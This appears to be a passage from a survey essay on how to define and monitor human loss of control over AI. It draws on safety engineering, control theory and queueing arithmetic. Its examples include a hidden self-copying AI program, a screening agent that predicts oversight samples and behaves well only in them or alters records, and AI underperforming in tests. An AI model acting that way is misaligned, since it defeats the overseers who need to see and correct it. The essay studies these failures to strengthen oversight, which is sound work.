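A different tradition defines control by what happens in the world. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that treats a factory, an airline or a hospital as a control system. Engineers first write down safety constraints, which are limits that the whole system must stay within. For a chemical reactor, one might be a maximum temperature. If the reactor exceeds it, the operators have lost control, whether because a valve stuck, a sensor failed or a manager cut the night shift.

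On this view, people can lose control even if every AI system obeys its instructions. For example, one AI system might be told to charge a city's buses when electricity is cheapest, and another to run the city's water pumps when electricity is cheapest. The first night that both run at the same hour, they overload a substation and cause a blackout. An inspector who checked each system against its instructions would find nothing wrong.

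Barrett and colleagues also report a view on which loss of control is a harm in itself. On this view, a passenger whose brake pedal does nothing has been harmed even if the car stops at every red light. They contrast this with the more common view that loss of control is a dangerous state that may lead to harm. The more common view suits a safety inspectorate better because it directs attention to what could go wrong next.

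Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by its effects. Their two measures are severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation is minor harm that people can easily contain, such as Operator's unwanted purchase.
- Bounded loss of control is great harm that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the affected systems offline.
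- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The *Playbook* counts only the two higher degrees as loss of control. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about 1.4 billion US dollars of damage, which is the 1 billion dollar threshold that the US government used for national-level events in 2011, adjusted for inflation. To draw up the scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. They could estimate the cost of 12, of which eight were bounded and four ended in extinction. None fell below the threshold, so they infer that the term doesn't cover smaller events. But people who write scenarios about AI naturally choose dramatic ones, so small events may be missing only because authors don't find them worth describing.

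A more serious weakness is that the scale does not measure severity and persistence separately. Stix and colleagues had no figures for how long each harm would last, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Every scenario therefore scores equally on both, and the scale cannot represent cases where they differ. For example, an AI system might have copied itself to thousands of computers without yet doing anything on them. It would be hard to remove but would have caused almost no economic damage. The scale would classify it as a deviation because the damage is so low, but deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. People monitoring AI would very much want to know about such a system before it caused serious damage.

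### Somebody who can answer for it

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that a human should keep control over the use of force but disagreed about what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. This person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

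A self-driving car fails the tracking condition if it cannot tell a child from a plastic bag, since its designers have good reason to want it to brake for the child. It fails the tracing condition if the engineers relied on the passenger to take over in an emergency but nobody told the passenger how. After a crash, the engineers and the passenger would blame each other, and neither would have been able to prevent it.

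Under these conditions, nobody has to watch every move the car makes, so long as it responds to the right reasons and somebody who understands it answers for it. An official who approves 500 recommendations an hour may still fail to provide meaningful human control, even though each one needs her approval. The conditions work best for dangers that people can learn from. Knowing who was responsible is useless after a catastrophe that nobody survives, although a person who expects to answer for a system will probably take more care beforehand.

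### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell think most of this literature focuses on the wrong thing, because people want control over AI systems for the sake of other things, such as a reliable food supply. So their paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that are certain to be met anyway don't count, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even though anyone who sets the goal of seeing the sun come up tomorrow will succeed. Luck doesn't count either, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

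Their framework has four aspects, and people can lose control through any of them:

1. People must be able to set goals and to change them. A driver on the way to the airport who refuses to leave a blocked road may miss the flight and lose the whole holiday, because he would not give up a small goal to save a larger one.
2. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, like the thermostat's.
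3. They need what Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough capacity to respond to whatever the environment throws at them.
4. The parts of an organisation must pursue goals that fit together. If a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for each parcel they scan at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcel there and keep it.

For Chin and colleagues, it makes no sense to ask whether control exists without saying who has it and over which goal. For example, a driver with a stolen parcel is in control of his own goal, while the delivery company has lost control of its own. A company that loses a truck in an accident, however, can send another and still deliver on time.

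Chin and colleagues claim that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, AI-written fake evidence can overwhelm a court. The judges still want to reach just verdicts, but they can no longer check the evidence. No AI system decides the cases, and none has escaped or disobeyed anyone. Fake submissions can overwhelm a scientific journal in the same way. Chin and colleagues add that such losses do not require superintelligence and have existed for a long time.

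The definition is so broad that it doesn't single out AI. People could overwhelm the same court with letters they forged themselves, and much of what the definition covers lies outside any AI regulator's powers. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to be settled in each context, so a regulator would still have to choose a numerical threshold. Another difficulty is that people can change their goals. In this framework, someone who cannot find work and decides to retire early has sensibly reset a goal. A society could give up one ambition after another in the same way and remain in control of whatever was left. Chin and colleagues guard against this by treating the replacement of productive goals with worse ones as a failure, but somebody then has to judge which goals are worse.

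### Three test cases

The differences between these definitions show most clearly in cases where no AI system rebels.

A water company lets an AI system set the dose of chlorine. The system carries out every order, including an order to stop. But the engineer who used to read its reports has retired, and the reports now go to a mailbox that nobody opens.

**The indispensable payment system.** A country runs its bank payments through an AI system. Supervisors see every payment as it happens and can switch the system off. But the banks have scrapped their old software and dismissed the people who ran it, so a shutdown would stop wages and food deliveries for weeks.

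In the slow handover scenario, councils, courts and lenders let AI systems advise on decisions, then draft them, and finally make them, over fifteen years. No accident ever happens. Officials are allowed to overrule any decision but hardly ever do, and the younger ones have never learned to decide a case without AI.

The table applies each definition to the three cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the wording, and several are open to argument.

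| Definition | Unwatched waterworks | Indispensable payment system | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and ability to act (Turchin) | Lost: nobody has the information | Lost for any fault that only a shutdown can fix | Lost only if somebody counts the handover as a danger |
| Four types (Yampolskiy) | Kept: the system obeys | Kept: the system obeys | Lost: control has become delegated |
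| Failure of implicit or aligned control (Uuk and colleagues) | Kept | Kept | Outside the definition |
| EU Code of Practice | Kept | Depends on what "ability" means | Kept |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Kept | Kept while supervision works | Lost in its "passive" form |
| Degrees of harm (Stix and colleagues) | Kept: no harm yet | Kept, but in a "state of vulnerability" | Left out |
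| Safety constraints (Barrett and colleagues) | Kept until the dose leaves the safe range | Kept until payments fail | Lost only if it breaks a written constraint |
| Meaningful human control (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Lost if nobody else answers for the system | Probably kept | Lost once nobody responsible understands the decisions |
| Setting and reaching goals (Chin and colleagues) | Lost as far as supervision goes | Lost: people cannot change course | Lost once people no longer set the goals |

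At the waterworks, an inspector who followed the EU Code would order the system to stop, see it stop, and be satisfied. The company could still act if it knew of a problem, but it has no way of finding out. Chin and colleagues could be read more leniently, since the system's own sensors may keep the water safe, and the company would then get what it wants. But if new research showed that the dose was too high for infants, nobody at the company would know what dose the system was using. To remedy this, an inspector could test the monitoring itself by arranging for the reports to stop for a week and seeing whether anyone calls to ask why.

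The payment system raises the question of what counts as being able to intervene. Suppose it starts to hold back payments from small banks, and the supervisors notice the same afternoon. If they can correct the fault while the system runs, they have control over it. If only a shutdown would help, they could stop the system, but no responsible official would do so. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and hold that only the latter counts towards control. That reading is better for a definition meant to prevent harm, because an intervention does not protect anyone if everybody knows it will not happen. The Code's wording does not settle whether an intervention that nobody would make counts, or whether humans have lost control when they can direct and modify a model but not shut it down.

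Stix and colleagues would describe the payment system as part of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They expect society to reach such a state unless it carefully manages the pressure to rely on AI, and they recommend emergency plans among other precautions. A monitoring regime designed for this risk would cover the banks as well as the AI system. It would measure how many hours the banks could work without the system and how many people still knew how to do so. Switching the system off for an hour on a quiet Sunday would test both better than a questionnaire.

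The slow handover is the hardest case because the definitions differ on whether anything has gone wrong. Yampolskiy holds that people under delegated control are not in charge, even if the AI system treats them well. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes a "passive" loss of control. As Uuk and colleagues explain it, competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions until these become too complex or opaque to oversee, but they leave this form out of their review. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, although they call loss of control "a creeping problem" whose starting point may be hard to find. The causes of loss of control that the Code lists, which Barrett and colleagues quote, are behaviors or properties of a model, such as deception, self-replication and misalignment, and do not include a court in which no judge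 can decide a case alone.

Handing over decisions is a loss of control if people can no longer reverse it, even if they are content with it. A patient who delegates decisions to a surgeon keeps control of her life because, until the anaesthetic, she can still choose another surgeon. After fifteen years, the courts in the example could not take their decisions back even if the public demanded it, since nobody would be left who could make them. People may lose the ability to reverse a handover years before they want to.

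A register of AI accidents would remain empty for all fifteen years. To detect the handover, a monitoring regime would have to track how often the officials overrule the system and how well they decide a sample of cases without it. A low rate of overruling is weak evidence of a handover, because officials may agree with a good system. If they also approve wrong recommendations that an inspector has deliberately inserted, they have stopped making the decisions themselves.

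## What observation and intervention each require

Turchin's definition of control combines gathering information and acting on it, two abilities that control engineers define exactly. A system is observable if somebody who knows how it works and what people have done to it can calculate its complete state from a limited number of measurements. It is controllable if a limited number of actions can bring it from any state to any other. A system can have either property without the other.

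The standard tests apply to linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the present action:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

Here x is the state, u is the action and y is the sensor reading. The matrix A describes how the state changes without any action, B describes where an action takes effect, and C describes what the sensor picks up.

### Two laboratories

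In a simple example, an AI program that copies itself without permission is running at two laboratories. Inspectors can count and delete copies at laboratory 1 but have no access to laboratory 2. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of copies at the two laboratories, the numbers a week later are:

x₁(t+1) = a·x₁(t) + c·x₂(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = b·x₂(t)

The state matrix A therefore has the rows (a, c) and (0, b). Security software at laboratory 1 finds some of the copies there each week, and a is the share that survive. Nobody looks for copies at laboratory 2, where their number multiplies by b each week. Each copy at laboratory 2 also sends an average of c new copies a week to laboratory 1. The zero in the second row means that nothing at laboratory 1 affects laboratory 2. The inspectors' action is u, which is negative when they delete copies.

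Suppose that a is 0.5, b is 2 and c is 0.1.

| Week | Laboratory 2 (hidden) | Count at laboratory 1, no deletions | Count at laboratory 1 if inspectors delete every copy they find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 800 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 120 | 80 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 220 | 160 |

Without deletions, the count at laboratory 1 falls in the first week and then stays level, although the hidden copies have quadrupled by week 2. The trend alone would reassure an inspector, but if she knows a and c, she can calculate the number of hidden copies. Half of the 120 copies at laboratory 1, or 60, should have survived the first week, but she counts 80. The other 20 came from laboratory 2. Since each copy there adds 0.1 copies to laboratory 1 per week, laboratory 2 must have had 200 copies at the start of the week. In general, x₂(t) = (x₁(t+1) − a·x₁(t) − u(t)) / c.

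The calculation works for any c except zero. In the formal test, engineers compare the sensor's row C, which is (1, 0), with the row CA, which is (a, c). The system is observable if neither row is a multiple of the other, which is true exactly when c is not zero. If c is zero, laboratory 1's records look the same whether laboratory 2 has 200 copies or none.

The test for controllability compares the columns B and AB, here (1, 0) and (a, 0). The second is a multiple of the first whatever the values of a, b and c, so the system is not controllable. The inspectors can see the number of copies at laboratory 2 double every week, but they cannot stop it, even by deleting every copy they find.

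How much this matters depends on b. If b is below 1, the copies at laboratory 2 die out without any action by the inspectors. Engineers call such a system stabilisable, because the part that nobody can influence dies out by itself. If b is exactly 1, the hidden copies stay at 200. If b is above 1, they multiply indefinitely, however good the monitoring is.

If the inspectors cut laboratory 1's connection to laboratory 2 to protect laboratory 1, c would fall to zero and they would lose their only evidence of what is happening in laboratory 2. If copies travelled only from laboratory 1 to laboratory 2, the inspectors could cut off the supply to laboratory 2 by cleaning laboratory 1, but they would never see whether that had been enough.

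Both tests give a yes or a no and assume perfect measurements, so a system can pass them and still be unmanageable in practice. A miscount of five copies at laboratory 1 changes the estimate for laboratory 2 by 50 if c is 0.1, and by 5,000 if c is 0.001. The tests also don't limit the size of an action or account for whether anybody would be willing to take it.

### More kinds of trouble than responses

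The laboratories have only one kind of trouble. Ashby's law of requisite variety, from which Chin and colleagues take one of their four aspects of control, is about how many kinds of trouble a controller can handle. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose an inspectorate could face 12 kinds of incident and has four responses, and that using the same response for two different kinds of incident always leads to different outcomes. At least one response then has to cover three or more kinds of incident, so there must be at least three possible outcomes. To get the same safe outcome every time, the inspectorate needs 12 responses. In general, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of kinds of incident divided by the number of responses.

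The assumption about different outcomes often fails, because one response can stop several kinds of incident. Cutting the power to a data centre can end a theft of files, a runaway copy or a faulty training run, though it also stops all the useful work in the building. Comparing the number of an inspectorate's legal powers with the number of possible incidents is therefore a poor test of adequacy. A better test is to ask, for each incident, whether at least one response would work and have acceptable drawbacks.

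### What a bit of information is worth

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can add to action. They measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an event that is certain has none. Their result is:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

A controller that observes a system before acting cannot remove more uncertainty about it than the maximum it could remove by acting blindly, plus the mutual information, which is what the controller learns about the system's state by observing it. Each bit of information therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

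A light in a locked cellar illustrates the result. The light is equally likely to be on or off, and its only control is a button upstairs that reverses its state. The owner wants it off, but if she presses the button without looking, the chances are still even. If a reliable indicator upstairs shows whether the light is on, she can press the button only when necessary, and the light will always end up off. The indicator's one bit of information lets her remove one bit of uncertainty about the light. Touchette and Lloyd work through the same case in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, using a binary digit that a controller can keep or flip, and also consider a faulty sensor. If the indicator is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits, and the light ends up on in one case out of ten.

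Officials can order a stop to every large AI training run in a country without knowing which one is dangerous, but they need to know this to stop only the dangerous one. Under a regime that observes little, they therefore have to rely on blunt interventions, which are expensive and which they will hesitate to use.

The result is an upper limit, and a controller can do much worse. Suppose the cellar light is on only once in a hundred times, and the owner still follows the indicator that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. She will leave the light on one time in ten, because most of the alarms she acts on are false. The indicator carries some information, but she would do better if she never pressed the button. Dangerous AI incidents are presumably rarer than one in a hundred, so inspectors who acted on every alarm from an imperfect detector could have the same problem.

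Removing uncertainty is also different from preventing harm. There is no more uncertainty about a light that is certain to be on than about one that is certain to be off. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy only a prerequisite for control.

The limit applies to a single round of observing and acting. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results for repeated rounds in physical systems, and the data-rate theorem gives the rate at which a controller needs information to stabilise a growing process. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to convex costs, in which each further step away from the target adds at least as much cost as the last. Such costs are closer to what a safety inspectorate cares about, but someone still has to decide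 how bad each outcome is.

### Why a controller needs a model

The inspector at laboratory 1 could infer the hidden copies only because she knew a and c. If she had believed that c was 0.2, she would have inferred 100 copies instead of 200 from the same records.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to prove that no controller can do without such knowledge. In one of its examples, an airport's control tower is the regulator, the aircraft are the system, and snow and mechanical faults are the disturbances. The paper calls a regulator optimal if the outcomes have as little entropy as possible. Its theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule with one action for each state of the system.

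To prove this, suppose that the tower's orders in the same situation sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. The tower could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it was not optimal. If a tower is optimal, then, all the orders its controllers might give in one situation lead to the same outcome. The tower can drop all but one of them, leaving the fixed rule.

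This is much less than the title suggests. "Model" here means only the mapping, which may treat many states alike. A tower that closed the airport every day would have a model in this sense, and it would count as optimal because the outcome would never vary. The theorem also allows for more complicated regulators that do equally well without being models. It assumes that the system's statistics stay roughly constant. It also assumes that the regulator can choose its action according to the system's actual state, so it does not cover an inspector with poor sensors. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that "model" has so many possible meanings that their claim might seem true by choice of definition, but they think their version is worth stating.

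Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* goes further, stating that any regulator that can keep a system's fluctuations within limits must have both enough variety and a representation that preserves the system's structure. That may be good advice, but the 1970 proof does not establish it for every such regulator.

Conant and Ashby distinguish between error-controlled and cause-controlled regulation. Error-controlled regulation responds after something has gone wrong, as when a cow's body produces more heat after its blood has cooled. Cause-controlled regulation responds to the disturbance itself. In their example, the cow's skin senses cold air, and its body warms up before its blood can cool. Error-controlled regulation always leaves some variation in the outcome, because an error has to occur before it can be corrected. That is acceptable for a cow's temperature, but an event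 that nobody survives can't be corrected afterward. A regime against existential risk therefore has to act on causes and early signs, which requires some understanding of what they lead to.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose method Barrett and colleagues use, includes this understanding in her four conditions for control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012):

- **Goal:** the controller must have a goal, such as a limit that the process must not exceed.
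- **Action:** it must be able to affect the state of the process.
- **Model:** it must have a model of the process.
- **Observability:** it must be able to find out what state the process is in.

Turchin's shorter definition includes only observability (passive information gathering) and action (the ability to act). He could leave out the goal because he had one in mind throughout, preventing a global catastrophe. An AI regulator has to set more specific limits, and Barrett and colleagues warn that governments and companies may not agree on them. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet a few modest fairness conditions.

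The model condition restores the foresight that Turchin's shortened definition left out. At laboratory 2, inspectors who know that b is 2 can predict that 3,200 copies will become 6,400 in a week, which no count at laboratory 1 could show by itself. In Turchin's example of the scientist who alters a virus, the model is the knowledge of what the virus would do outside the laboratory.

Controllers may not have the model they need. Barrett and colleagues describe a human controller's model as an understanding that comes from education and experience, and nobody has experience of a catastrophe that has never happened. The model can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If an AI system performs below its real ability in tests, its developers will design their safeguards for a weaker system than the one they deploy.

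### An AI agent that screens chats

Barrett and colleagues apply Leveson's method to an imaginary intelligence agency that has legal access to the chat groups of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the conversations and alerts human intelligence officers when somebody seems to be planning a bombing. The loss to avoid is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the dangerous state that could lead to it is an unidentified threat.

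The human overseers control the AI agent, which is itself a monitoring instrument, rather than trying to control the suspects directly. They get feedback on the agent's performance by sampling both the conversations it flagged and those it did not, and by comparing its alerts with information about bomb threats from other sources. If they find a fault, they can update the agent, change the terms it looks for, or add another check before officers act on an alert.

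The analysis looks for failures in each part of the loop:

- The overseers, who are the controller, may not know what good screening looks like, or may rely on the agent so heavily that they put up with its mistakes. They may also miscalculate its error rate from the samples.
- The actuator is the means of changing the agent. Testing and approval may delay an update while the suspects are already using new code words.
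- The controlled process is the screening itself. An agent whose training taught it to value privacy might fail to flag a threat because doing so would identify the people involved.
- The sensor is the feedback from the samples. An agent that can predict which conversations the overseers will sample could behave well in those and ignore instructions in the rest, or it could alter a conversation so that its decision looks correct.

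Overseers can also make things worse by correcting an agent that is right. In one scenario, the agent discovers patterns that indicate a bombing better than the overseers' list of terms. The overseers notice that it has not flagged some conversations containing those terms and force it to return to the list. They have good feedback and full power over the agent, but lack only an accurate model of why it behaves as it does.

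An agent that can alter records or predict the sampling can corrupt the first feedback channel. The second uses information that does not pass through the agent, but it works only if somebody else has heard of the threat, which may not happen until there is an explosion. Ordinary sampling is also likely to miss rare failures, even if the agent is honest. If one million unflagged conversations include five real threats, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing any of them. An agency that depended on sampling would do better to insert invented threats and count how many the agent catches, provided that the agent cannot tell them from real ones.

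Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply. Because the agency is imaginary, the exercise shows that the method can produce a list of plausible failures, but not that it finds the failures that would matter in a real agency. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that their framework is better than others, and they note that no method of hazard analysis is known to find every danger. They consider only a simple control loop, in which people oversee a process that contains AI, and only while the system is operating.

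These restrictions exclude much of what a monitoring regime has to deal with, including regulators and other higher layers of control, groups of AI agents that work together, and people who deliberately try to defeat the controls. The last exclusion is awkward in the study's example about terrorism, which treats suspects' new code words as a change in the environment, although the suspects may have adopted them in response to the screening. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the framework would work for artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, for which they say there can be no evidence yet. They suggest that even a failed attempt to design a control loop would be useful, because it could show designers that they should not build the system.

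### A formula for the power to intervene

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, look more closely at intervention. They argue that an off-switch can stop one machine without stopping the process it belongs to, because other copies may be running elsewhere or people may already have acted on its output. They write the capacity to intervene as a function of six quantities:

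C(int) = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

The table explains the six. The last column is not theirs, and suggests how an inspectorate could test each one.

| Quantity | Meaning | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| L, localisation | Finding the systems that take part in the dangerous process | Hide a harmless program in one data centre and time the search |
| O, observability | Seeing behavior that has serious consequences | Stage incidents and count how many appear in the reports |
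| A, authority | Having somebody with effective power to order an intervention | Request an order at three in the morning |
| I, isolation | Being able to cut off or stop the parts involved | Count the test copies still running an hour after the order |
| D, dependence | How far important services rely on the system | Measure how long a hospital can work without it |
| B, fallback | Having independent alternatives | Run the backup with the main supplier disconnected |

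As it stands, the formula measures nothing, because Sienicki and Sienicki give no units for the six quantities and no rule for combining them. They say themselves that it is neither a calibrated index nor a specified function. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose an inspectorate has no authority and scores zero there, but scores 0.9 out of 1 on the other five quantities, with low dependence counting as a high score. Averaging the scores gives 0.75, which is fairly high. Multiplying them gives zero, which is more accurate because nobody has to obey the inspectorate.

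Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that redundancy can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but extra copies of the dangerous process make it harder to stop. Backups therefore help only if they do not share the fault.

The formula is only a checklist in mathematical notation, but it is a good one. For example, it is right to list localisation separately. If the copying program were multiplying at the same rate in two hidden laboratories, and both sent copies to laboratory 1 at the same rate, inspectors could calculate that there were 200 hidden copies in total. But they could never work out from laboratory 1 how many were in each, so they would not know which building to search. Dependence and fallback also belong on the list, because they affect whether an official who can shut a system down will dare to do so.

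The list has no separate entry for a model or for time, so an inspectorate could score well on all six quantities and still misunderstand what it sees, or understand it too late. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss models and time elsewhere. In their view, a person who reviews an AI system's decisions has real control only if she has usable evidence, enough time to study it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens.

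They are just as cautious about what they call the capability–control gap, a broader formula that subtracts society's capacity for control from the capabilities of AI. The two have no common scale, and converting both to scores between 0 and 1 would not make them comparable. A widening gap also would not prove that control was inadequate, since the safeguards might have started with a large margin. They recommend setting separate requirements for different kinds of failure, because a single score could hide a fatal weakness behind improvements elsewhere. For instance, an inspectorate could compare the number of alarms that arrive in a day with the number its staff can investigate.

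## How many accidents control must catch

Turchin's requirement that control be "higher than the level of accidents" is testable if read as a claim about frequency. It could mean that control stops a large enough share of the events that might grow into catastrophes, that inspectors can handle cases at least as fast as they arrive, or that control improves at least as fast as the danger grows. Simple arithmetic shows what each reading would require.

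### Ten misses in fifty years

A precursor is an event that can grow into a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, such as an AI system starting to copy itself out of a data centre. Suppose that r precursors occur each year and that control stops a share c of them, the interception rate. Each one it misses has a chance q of becoming a catastrophe. Catastrophes then occur at an average rate of r(1 − c)q a year. If the events are independent, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is:

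S = exp(−r(1 − c)qT)

The table assumes 1,000 precursors a year, a q of 0.001 and a period of 50 years.

| Interception rate | Precursors missed in 50 years | Chance of a catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 24,500 | Practically certain |
| 90% | 5,000 | 99% |
| 99% | 500 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 5% |
| 99.98% | 10 | 1% |

Control that stops 51 per cent of precursors is almost useless here, even though it is literally higher than the level of accidents because it stops more than it misses. Keeping to a tolerated risk of 1 per cent over the 50 years means stopping about 99.98 per cent of precursors, which allows ten misses. The number of misses allowed is roughly the tolerated risk divided by q, so it stays at ten however many precursors there are. With 10,000 precursors a year, control would have to stop 99.998 per cent of them.

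The requirement is so strict because, in the example, about one catastrophe a year would occur without any control. If uncontrolled accidents would cause only one catastrophe a century, an interception rate of 98 per cent would be enough to keep the risk at the same 1 per cent.

Engineers often work backwards in this way from a tolerated risk to the performance they need. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements in space, sets a target of a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century, which limits the risk of catastrophe to about one in 10,000 a year. If one kind of dangerous breakdown begins once every ten years and is allowed to account for all of that risk, the settlers can fail to repair it at most once in 1,000 times. The study presents this figure as a requirement rather than a measured failure rate, and the 99 per cent as a design example rather than a standard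 for society. The 1 per cent used here is likewise an example rather than a standard.

Such a rate is hard to demonstrate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across several organisations, recommends testing human overseers with planted failures, much as the imaginary intelligence agency could test its screening agent with invented threats. A few hundred tests would give a fair estimate of a rate near 90 per cent. But a company would need about 15,000 tests without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that its overseers catch 99.98 per cent of failures.

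A good safety record is even weaker evidence. With 99 per cent interception, the example averages one catastrophe a century, so the chance of a decade without one is about 90 per cent. With 99.98 per cent interception, the chance is 99.8 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore do little to distinguish the two regimes, although the risk over 50 years is 39 per cent under the first and 1 per cent under the second. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* similarly argues that a prototype's successful decade cannot by itself establish that a settlement is safe for a century.

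### More alarms than inspectors

Suppose an inspectorate receives an average of ten alarms a day and can investigate exactly ten a day. If five arrive on Monday and fifteen on Tuesday, five are left on Tuesday evening, because the staff could not use Monday's spare hours for alarms that had not yet arrived. Staff can clear a backlog on quiet days, but any capacity left after that is lost. When capacity only equals average arrivals, the average backlog therefore grows without limit in the long run.

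In the simplest model of a queue, alarms arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single team handles them one at a time at an average rate μ. The average time from an alarm to the end of its investigation is 1/(μ − λ). If ten alarms arrive a day, this time is ten days when the team can handle 10.1 a day, one day at 11, and half a day at 12. Capacity 1 per cent above the alarm rate is therefore enough to prevent an endless backlog, but leaves a dangerous system running for ten days on average.

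*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the same theory to human operators who approve or refuse the actions agents propose. It concludes that a company cannot decide which actions need approval without also deciding how many operators will be on duty. If no operator can respond while an action could still be undone, the framework requires the system to treat the action as refused.

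The staff also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose an inspectorate records ten million events in a year, including the 1,000 precursors, and its software flags every precursor but also 1 per cent of the harmless events. The software will raise about 101,000 alarms. If the inspectorate can carry out 1,100 investigations a year, it has enough capacity for every precursor but can investigate only about one alarm in 92. If it picks alarms at random, it will stop about 11 precursors. Even if the software flagged only one harmless event in 10,000, about half of the alarms would be false, and the staff could investigate just over half of the total.

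The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of software that detects malicious commands, found far more false alarms than expected, but it recommends accepting more of them and having human analysts sort them rather than risk missing a real attack. That is good advice as long as the analysts have time to spare, but once they are overloaded, each extra false alarm can cause them to miss an attack.

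Overload also makes the investigations worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI-written material, cites evidence from patent offices. When examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. An understaffed inspectorate would probably respond similarly, closing cases quickly and keeping its queue short while its interception rate fell.

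AI could help with the investigations, but the queue can grow even when the average case takes less time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that handles tasks by hand or with AI, and counts the time people spend correcting the AI's mistakes. With AI, most tasks become quicker, but a few take much longer. For example, an officer receives one alarm an hour on average, at random times, and always needs 40 minutes to investigate it. An alarm then waits 40 minutes on average before she starts. With AI, nine in ten investigations take five minutes, but the tenth takes four and a quarter hours because she has to fix an error. Her average investigation time falls to 30 minutes, yet the average wait rises to almost two hours, because alarms that arrive during a long case have to wait for it to finish. When a team is already overloaded, AI can stabilize the queue only if it reduces the total time people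 spend on the work, including corrections.

If the workload keeps growing, extra capacity delays overload only briefly. Naito calculates that when a load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95 per cent of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. These results assume steady compound growth, and Naito describes the underlying model of review capacity as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

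Naito proposes limiting how much work an institution admits for review. This protects the reviewers, but Naito acknowledges that the backlog will still grow unless the institution admits a shrinking share of a growing demand. Precursors cannot be held in a queue as patent applications can, so a regulator of AI would have to apply the limit earlier, to the activities that produce them, for instance by restricting the number of agents a company may run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends that when a company's reviewers have more work than they can handle, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or bring in more reviewers. The first two options require the power to intervene.

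### Correcting a model of growing danger

In a 2018 draft, Shovelain and Turchin tried to calculate how quickly the danger could grow. When Turchin posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, he noted that work on it had stopped that year. He now thinks AI and warfare with billions of drones outweigh the other risks, but he still believes the accumulated risk grows faster than exponentially.

The draft builds on *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), which assumes a fixed number of actors, each with the same small yearly chance of ending civilisation. With 10,000 actors and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, the total risk reaches 1 per cent after ten years. To gauge how many actors there might be, Sotos counted the people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques within eight years, and found almost 180,000.

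Shovelain and Turchin object that the number of actors will grow as technology becomes cheaper. They assume that it doubles every two years, and draw this curve for the accumulated risk after x years:

1 − 0.99999^(x·e^(0.5x))

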